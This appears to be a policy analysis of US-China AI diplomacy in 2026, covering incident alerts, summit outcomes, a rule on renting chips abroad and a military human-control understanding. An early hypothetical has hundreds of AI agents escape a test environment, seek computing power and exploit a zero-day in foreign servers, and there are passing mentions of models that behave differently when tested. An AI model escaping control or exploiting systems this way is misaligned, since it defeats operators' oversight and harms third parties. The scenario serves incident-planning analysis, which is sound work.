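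Governments have written rules like this for other dangers. Under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which China and the United States have joined, a country must immediately notify countries that could be affected by a release of radiation, and tell them what happened, when and exactly where. AI incidents are harder to define. A damaged reactor stays in one place and other countries can measure its radiation themselves, but an AI agent can act on computers in many countries at once and may look like an ordinary hacker.

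The hardest choice is which incidents should trigger an alert. Bessent's test would limit alerts to incidents that might threaten national security, which would keep the number small but exclude early signs of trouble. The agents that took over the German wiki did not threaten national security, yet the MSS blamed silence about them for a worse incident later. A lower threshold would catch such cases but also produce many alerts about harmless faults, and officials might stop reading the alerts.

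The two governments would also have to decide who sends an alert, who receives it, how soon it must arrive and what it must contain. These choices affect one another. Suppose a US company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills at 9 p.m. on a summer Friday in California, which is noon on Saturday in Beijing.

| Hours after the escape | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Several hundred agents get out of their test environment and look for more computing power |
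| 2 | Some use an unknown flaw to enter a Chinese cloud company's servers, which also hold hospital records |
| 5 | Chinese engineers notice the intruder |
| 9 | The US company discovers the escape and shuts down the agents it can reach |
| 10 | The company tells the US government |

At hour 5 the Chinese engineers have good reason to suspect an intelligence operation, because the traffic comes from American servers, the flaw is a zero-day, and the intruder is working on hundreds of machines at once. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that, with so little trust between the major powers, governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Chinese officials might publicly accuse Washington or order a counterattack. The US government cannot reassure them because it does not yet know about the intrusion.

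Bessent's threshold is hard to apply at hour 9 because the company cannot judge how serious the incident is for China. It can see which foreign addresses its agents reached, but not that the machines hold hospital records. A rule would work better if it depended on facts the sender can observe, such as whether an AI system has acted outside its operator's control and entered computers in the other country.

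The alert then has to reach someone who can use it. China's computer emergency response centre could start blocking the agents at once, while the foreign ministry would have to find the right engineers late on a Saturday night. On the American side, the alert depends on the company reporting its own mistake, and it may hesitate because the report could lead to lawsuits or an investigation. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a Singapore research institute, told Lim and Kok that the proposal left out the private sector.

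The sooner an alert is due, the less detail it can contain. If the rules allowed three days, a common deadline in data-breach laws, Beijing might have retaliated long before the alert arrived. If they allowed one hour, the first message would go out before anyone understood the incident. A short alert followed by a fuller report would be a reasonable compromise. The alert could give the time of the escape, the addresses the agents were using and a statement that no US agency had ordered the intrusion.

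Deciding whether to disclose the flaw itself is more delicate. If Washington describes it, the Chinese company can protect the hospital records, but the MSS learns of a weakness it could use elsewhere until the software's maker fixes it. If Washington keeps it secret, the servers stay open to any agents still running. The US government could tell the software's maker and the Chinese side at the same time, which would shorten the period of danger but not eliminate it.

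Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the alert, since a government that had ordered a real attack could claim it was an accident. Chinese engineers could compare the addresses and times in the alert with their own records, and check whether the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it would. This qualifies Sun's point about trust. The two governments can set up the system without trusting each other, but the first alerts will be much less useful than those sent after earlier ones have proved accurate.

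If the agents ran on a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model, there might be no warning, because the developer would not know about the escape and the person running the agents might be in a third country. A system between two governments would then help only if one government detected the agents some other way.

### Doubts about whether anyone would use it

The two countries have had direct lines before, but they worked poorly. Lim and Kok write that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call with the US defence secretary.

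On both occasions the problem was Beijing's unwillingness to talk, which better equipment would not have solved. Chinese leaders may want time to agree on a position, or may see an immediate conversation as a way for Washington to make an incident look less serious. Harjani thought the AI proposal was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. A duty to send written alerts might suit Beijing better than a telephone line, since officials can receive a message without replying at once.

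### A channel, but no duty to notify

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. Both governments then published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet that gives the American version.

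| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

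The agreement on incidents seems weaker than the notification system Bessent had proposed five days earlier, which would have required each government to warn the other when certain things happened. The September text would give the two sides a channel but no stated duty to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The negotiators may have left this for later meetings. Beijing may also have been unwilling to accept a duty to notify, or American agencies may not have wanted one. Neither government has said which explanation is correct.

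The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Unless the two governments agree on which channel to use first, an AI agent's intrusion into a military network could lead to separate messages through both channels, perhaps with conflicting accounts.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. On AI, the two governments confirmed a dialogue that Bessent had already described as established and promised to set up a channel.

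### Did Xi agree to say "super intelligence"?

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence. Trump dislikes calling the technology "artificial" and had already used his preferred term at the United Nations that month. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a future AI far more capable than any human, but the White House uses it for AI in general.

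Chinese accounts do not support the claim. Xinhua's English list uses "AI" throughout and includes no agreement on terminology. Caixin used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*, in its headline on the results. Guo still said "AI" on 28 September, as did Foreign Minister Wang Yi in October. Xi may have agreed politely in conversation, or agreed that Americans could use the term. If he promised that China would use it, his government did not do so even in its first announcement.

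The difference could matter if the two governments write detailed rules. Someone who knows only the researchers' meaning might think an "SI incident" must involve a superhuman system, which would exclude nearly everything the channel is for. For now the two texts seem to cover the same things under different names, and Beijing has avoided an argument by saying nothing about the American claim.

### Beijing's priorities

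After the summit, the two governments kept competing over what the talks would cover. On 23 October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the leaders' next meeting, in November, might produce cooperation on AI. Public statements from September and October show most of what Beijing was asking for.

Human control of AI is the priority that Chinese leaders stated most clearly. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), the Chinese account of the White House meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two sides should maintain human control over AI and work together to prevent its "misuse and abuse". Wang repeated the call for human control on 23 October. Trump was less worried, and had called fears that AI might threaten humanity's survival a "sick conspiracy" to help China,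 according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

Xi's position committed him to little, since he proposed no limit on what developers may build. The published results mention "risks and benefits" but not human control. In 2024 Biden and Xi had at least agreed that humans should control one decision, the use of nuclear weapons.

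Beijing also said publicly that it wanted equal standing. Guo described the dialogue on 28 September as part of a relationship built on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In practice, this would mean writing rules jointly. Wang wanted the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China saw Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI, though Berkowitz thought that by making the deal he had acknowledged China as a serious competitor.

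It is less clear whether Beijing sought relief from technology restrictions in the talks. The Ministry of Commerce publicly and forcefully criticized the restrictions in July and October. At the White House, Xi said more gently that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". But neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor the list of results includes a request about chips. The only specific request on record, for easier access to high-bandwidth memory, comes from unnamed sources in 2025.

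The relief Beijing did get in September came through trade. The two sides agreed to extend the results of their October 2025 talks in Kuala Lumpur, which had led to the truce on new controls, and to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The trade channel may explain why Xi did not press the point in discussing AI. Because He and Bessent handled both subjects, Beijing could raise chips as a trade matter and keep its statements on AI friendly.

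The two governments openly disagree about the United Nations' role in governing AI. At the briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement looked more like the limited American approach than China's broader one, and asked whether China was changing its position (Sputnik's Chinese service). Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Four weeks later, Wang called for globally applicable rules, which Washington had already refused.

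Protection from American hacking tools is the priority with the least public evidence behind it. The minister of state security described the danger of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in September but did not ask Washington for anything. The evidence that Chinese officials wanted access to such models, or reassurance about them, comes from unnamed sources Bloomberg quoted in August and from US officials who described a Chinese request in Singapore. Xi's words about misuse could cover a cyberattack by a US agency, but they could equally refer to criminals.

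The two lists compare as follows:

| Subject | Beijing | Evidence | Washington | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI | Keep it under human control | Stated | Avoid new curbs on developers | Stated |
| Standing | Write rules as equals | Stated | Stay ahead of China | Stated |
| Technology | End restrictions on Chinese companies | Complaint stated, specific requests reported | Stop Chinese companies copying US models | Complaint stated, place on the agenda reported |
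| Forum | The United Nations as main channel | Stated | No move towards global governance | Stated |
| Cyberattacks | Reassurance about US models, or access to them | Reported | Keep models from non-state actors, and alerts about incidents | Stated |

The lists overlap mainly in the last row, and only partly there. Both governments want to stop criminals from using powerful models. But Bessent's protocol would not restrain US intelligence agencies, which Chinese officials reportedly fear, or the state-backed Chinese hackers whom Washington fears. The small overlap probably explains why the two sides agreed on a channel for incidents and left everything else on both lists to later talks.

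### Do the talks give insight or buy time?

Some former US officials think Washington gains from the talks even if they lead to no agreement. One of them, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue gives "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without it, she said, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

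Chinese officials can read that last remark in American newspapers, which gives them a reason to reveal little, and they will prepare what they say accordingly. The Americans made no publicly known discovery about Chinese AI at the Geneva meeting, though they would probably have kept one secret. Chinese officials can also learn from the talks, and may gain more from discussing closed US models than Americans do from discussing Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish many of theirs.

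Sceptics in Washington could argue instead that China is behind, and that talks help it catch up by making the US government reluctant to impose new restrictions. Some evidence supports this. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores after DeepSeek's September release, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Washington also reportedly held back sanctions and export controls in late 2025 to protect its truce with Beijing.

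But that restraint came months before the two leaders agreed to discuss AI. If Beijing hoped the AI talks would hold off American measures, they had not done so by October. The US agencies published their distillation advisory 12 days before the New York session, and the DeepSeek ban followed a month after it. Chinese developers would probably have narrowed the gap without any dialogue.

Beijing could still gain time from the talks if Washington later delayed a planned chip rule to keep them going. The link with trade makes such a delay easier, and it makes the sceptics' argument stronger than it would be if the talks were purely technical.

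Specialists who met at Brookings on 6 October suggested ways the two governments could make the talks useful while disclosing little. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building secure sandboxes. Both countries need better sandboxes, and an engineer can explain how to build one without revealing how to build a stronger model.

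James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model for the talks. He said the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. An agreement on those alone would leave out most of what Beijing wants, including relief from chip controls and limits on American cyber tools. Chan still thought an official dialogue mattered, even if it began modestly, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

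## November and December 2026: limits on rented chips and the Shenzhen summit

The September summit gave the two governments a channel for AI incidents but did not settle their dispute over chips. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing had already condemned it and threatened countermeasures, but the leaders were friendly in public. After returning home, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

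### Why renting had been legal

In 2009 BIS advised companies that selling computing power over a network was not subject to US export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that nobody could legally ship to it in China, and the largest Chinese developers did so with thousands of chips at a time.

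Members of Congress had long wanted to close this gap, and the House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, also links the rule to suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But Morrison Foerster warn that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rental deals. If BIS acts on those assertions, data-centre owners could face penalties for deals that its own opinions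 had seemed to allow.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the BIS press release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side in the trade and AI talks, so Beijing could hardly blame the rule on officials outside those talks.

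Trump acknowledged that the Treasury and the Commerce Department had disagreed over Megaspeed. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. If Trump was right, concern for relations with Beijing slowed an American control, as sceptics of the talks had feared. Washington still issued a broader control three days before a summit.

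### Who needs a licence

The rule does not ban renting. It requires a licence to supply chips to certain data centres, so that BIS can decide which of them may serve Chinese customers on a large scale. A supplier has to answer four questions:

1. Are the goods covered? The rule applies to controlled AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
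2. Who will use the computing power? The rule applies to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran.
3. How much will those companies get? The limit is 12 million TPP.
4. Does the supplier know this? In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the rule by refusing to ask.

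A supplier needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if the goods are covered and it knows that such customers will get more than the limit. BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it has applied to most exports of powerful chips to China.

Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 H100s to serve a Chinese AI developer. The exporter would need a licence before shipping them. If the operator bought the chips for Japanese customers and used them to serve the Chinese developer a year later, the operator itself would need a licence, because the rule also covers later changes of use. It would need one even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

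Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not avoid the controls either. Many US export rules exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but BIS allows no such exemption here.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

or about 760. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's TPP, so about 330 of them would reach the limit. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and five full racks would exceed it.

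The cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model makes a useful comparison, because DeepSeek published the details. It had 2,048 H800s, which score the same as H100s, for a total of about 32.4 million TPP. The table sets this beside some other amounts of computing power:

| Computing power | TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, used to refine DeepSeek's V4-Pro | About 12 million | About equal |
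| One buyer's yearly allowance under an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek's V3 cluster | 32.4 million | 2.7 times |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | About 1.3 billion | Over 100 times |

In the case shown in the third row, a company could still train a model like V3 on rented chips, but it would take longer. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. On 758 chips, the same work would take about 3,680 hours, or five months instead of two. V4-Pro needed about three times as many operations, so at the same speed its main training would take about 14 months, and by then competitors would probably have released a better model.

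Later stages of development fit under the limit more easily. The Ascend cluster in the table was large enough to refine V4-Pro. A Chinese company could also run models for customers within the limit. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for its very large K3, and 758 H100s would make 11 groups of that size.

The limit is still strict by the standards of earlier US policy. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule included a licence exception that allowed any single recipient to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The two limits measure different things, since the older one counted chips delivered each year and the new one counts computing power supplied to certain customers. But the comparison suggests the officials who wrote the new rule were worried about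 medium-sized clusters as well as giant ones.

### Splitting the work between sites

The rule counts "linked data centers" together so that operators can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of five sites linked this way is supplying 3,500 H100s, or about 55 million TPP, and needs a licence.

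This is a sensible way to catch large training runs. A developer that wants to train one model on all 3,500 chips must connect the sites, which puts them over the limit. A company that only wants to run a finished model can stay under the limit by putting a copy at each site to serve separate users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use, while Beijing's own limits on the H200 do the reverse.

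The definition may also cover more than intended. Large cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and move work to wherever chips are available. If an operator has small Chinese customers in several countries, its whole network might count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggest that such operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If an operator has ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each, no single customer comes near the limit, but together they exceed it.

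### Existing customers have until February

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS presumably means that it could stop them from buying more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years. But an operator nearing the end of a profitable contract might take the risk.

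Under the rule, a Chinese developer halfway through a long training run does not know whether the company renting it chips will get a licence. The developer could end the run early, move it to a smaller cluster, or use as much computing power as possible before February. The last option would briefly increase the activity that Washington wants to stop.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see online, saying they did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should help Chinese shopping and social media companies that serve foreign users, including ByteDance. However, the same chips can also train language models, so an operator relying on the exemption would need some way to see what its customer is doing.

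### New licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

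Companies based in the United States, or owned by a US-based parent, do not need this licence as long as the supplier files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. A Malaysian cloud company that wants 100 H100s for Malaysian hospitals would therefore need a licence, while an American competitor there would not. The American company would still need a licence under the other part of the rule if it supplied Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP.

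This gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia, which governments there may resent. Washington has also warned those governments not to tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from countries that do, tighten their access to chips or put local companies on the Entity List.

The rule covers far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule did. BIS formally repealed most of the earlier rule at the same time, including its control on unpublished model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, so its repeal changes little in practice.

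BIS also tightened its checks on chip designers. A factory that makes advanced processors must presume they are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, and BIS now allows fewer ways to show this when the designer or its owner is based in a place where exports need a licence. These checks are meant to stop orders like the one that reportedly got Huawei chips made by TSMC.

### Ways around the rule

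BIS wrote the rule for overseas data centres. It does not seem to reach Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States, because a server shipped from an American factory to an American data centre never leaves the country. This gap is less serious because American officials can monitor domestic data centres more easily than foreign ones and could cut off a customer faster.

Chinese developers may also rent chips through companies that are not formally Chinese. The rule depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. BIS expects suppliers to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but an intermediary in a third country can sign the contract and pass the computing power on. Smugglers have used similar layers of companies to hide the buyers of physical chips. Operators that rent out chips have better evidence than chip sellers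 do, because they can see when customers log in and how heavily they use the chips. They could use those records to spot a disguised customer, though a dishonest operator could ignore them.

The effect on China depends partly on how Beijing responds. Measured by TPP, the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong have about seven times the computing power of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. If Chinese officials released them and found enough electricity to run them, China could replace a good deal of its rented capacity with chips that Washington had already licensed. Officials could instead accept the shortage and push developers towards Huawei's chips.

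Beijing's Five-Year Plan proposed exploring computing infrastructure outside the mainland. The new rule makes that harder with American chips, and Huawei has few of its own to spare for foreign sites because it cannot meet demand at home.

BIS could still change the details. It called this an interim final rule, which means it is in force while the agency takes comments, due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

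### Two ministries reply

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for American laws that apply to companies in other countries. Guo said the rule interfered with normal trade and scientific cooperation, and that China would take "necessary steps" to protect its rights and interests.

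MOFCOM was more specific about how China might respond. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way". In July and October the ministry had promised only "all necessary measures". The spokesperson also said that the rule departed from the consensus the two leaders had reached, and asked Washington to return to consultation.

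The complaint about third countries has some force. A Thai data centre may have no American owner, staff or user, yet it now needs Washington's permission to rent its chips to a Chinese customer. Washington replies that the chips depend on US technology and that a supplier may set conditions on how buyers use it. Beijing made much the same claim with its rare earth controls of October 2025, which it has suspended but not renounced.

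MOFCOM left itself room to wait by attaching a condition to its threat. Existing rental contracts can continue until February, and BIS may grant some of the licences. A quick response would also have spoiled the summit Xi was about to host.

### An hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

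The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on Xi's view of AI. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against its security risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It used the American term when reporting Trump's words but wrote "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

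Xinhua also says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Its report does not mention chips, rented computing power or the AI incident channel that the leaders promised in September.

The summit produced little more on trade. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) notes that it brought no tariff changes. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easy. Xi appears to have taken a similar approach to AI, publicly repeating the part of the subject on which he and Trump were least likely to disagree.

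### The military understanding

On CNBC the next day, Bessent said it was very important that Trump and Xi had agreed at the meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Reuters described the understanding as requiring human involvement "and other safeguards", which it did not specify.

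The two accounts overlap less than Bessent's remarks suggest:

| Subject | Xinhua | Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Xi called for it in general | The leaders agreed on it for military decisions |
| Major military action by AI acting alone | Not mentioned | The leaders agreed not to allow it |
| Cooperation on AI | Both leaders called for it | US laboratories must keep their lead |
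| Rented chips | Not mentioned | Washington has "curtailed" remote access |

Both governments therefore report support for human control, but only Bessent has said that the leaders reached an understanding about military AI. Xinhua's silence is not a denial, because a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would fit what Xi has said since July. Beijing may have seen the exchange as conversation rather than an agreement, or may not have wanted to announce a limit on its armed forces before its generals worked out the details.

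Both governments reported the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but only the White House reported a September agreement to use the term "super intelligence". The Shenzhen understanding currently looks more like the September agreement, which gives some reason for caution.

If Beijing does accept it, the understanding would cover much more than nuclear weapons. Armed forces have strong reasons to let AI act alone in other situations. A drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a missile defence system may have only seconds to fire.

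Bessent described the promise in two ways that would treat these weapons differently. He first said it covered "any" military decision by an AI, which would include a single drone's choice to attack a truck. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that last version, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and let thousands of drones choose their targets all day.

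Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI. In the same interview he said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the American lead was the best defence against them. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security had described American models as a danger to Chinese networks. It is unclear from the 2024 promise or from Bessent's account of the new one whether a cyberattack counts as a military action, although cyberattacks are probably where AI agents can already do the most without a human.

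### How anyone could check

A promise about human control is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because satellites can photograph missile silos. Two drones that look the same may differ only in their software, which a technician can change after an inspector leaves. Letting the inspector read the software would expose its weaknesses to the country most likely to exploit them.

The two governments could start by exchanging their rules on which decisions need a person's approval, how senior that person must be and what he or she must see before giving it. The United States could begin with the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published in 2012 and revised in 2023. The exchange would show whether the two sides mean the same thing by "involved", though it would not prove that soldiers follow the rules.

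Records of individual decisions would provide better evidence. A weapons system could log each target, the time an officer approved it and what the officer had seen. To make later changes to the log detectable, each government could send the other a cryptographic hash of it every day, the same kind of short code that Anthropic published for undisclosed software flaws. After a disputed attack, a government could release the relevant part of its log, and the other could check it against the code. The code would not reveal the log's contents before then. The check would not detect entries that were false from the start.

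Such a log could also reveal when human involvement had become a formality. An officer who approved 200 targets in a minute, for example, would have spent 0.3 seconds on each and could not have judged whether the machine was right. A useful agreement would need to set a minimum standard for how the officer makes the decision, as well as require a signature.

Without access to each other's records, the two countries would have to rely on intelligence. Analysts could look for weapons that respond faster than a person could, or that keep coordinating attacks after losing contact with their commanders. Both are signs of autonomy, though a pre-programmed weapon with no AI might behave the same way. In September, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication, which could give officers a way to ask about a suspicious case.

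None of this can begin until the two governments have a shared text.

### Before Miami

The next chance to agree one is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Russian news agency Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend. It would be the leaders' fourth meeting of the year. The report cites only Trump and does not mention AI. Beijing usually confirms Xi's foreign trips just a few days ahead.

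In July, unnamed sources told the *South China Morning Post* that the United States, which is hosting the G20, had cut back the agenda and saw Miami as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). A smaller agenda leaves less room for the global AI rules that Beijing wants and the Trump administration has rejected, and is much better suited to an arrangement between the two leaders.

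AsiaOne reported in November that the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and the future of the trade truce were likely to be left for Miami. Several AI deadlines follow soon afterwards:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | The extended trade truce ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the BIS rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers need licences |

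This order of events lets both governments bargain over the rule without repealing it. BIS reviews licences case by case, so Washington could quietly approve some existing contracts in return for, say, steadier supplies of rare earths. Beijing could ask for a higher threshold while BIS is still taking comments. Bessent said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

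It is unclear whether Beijing has begun to carry out MOFCOM's threat. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no countermeasure, and Xi's expected trip suggests the dispute has not upset the wider truce. But Chinese officials can delay export licences for rare earths without announcing it, so the first sign of a response might be complaints from American manufacturers.

A China Briefing headline of 2 November reported proposed Chinese export curbs on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology. The proposal came two weeks before the BIS rule, so it cannot have been a response to it. If Beijing adopts the curbs, it could also decide which Chinese AI technology foreigners may have, much as Washington does with chips.
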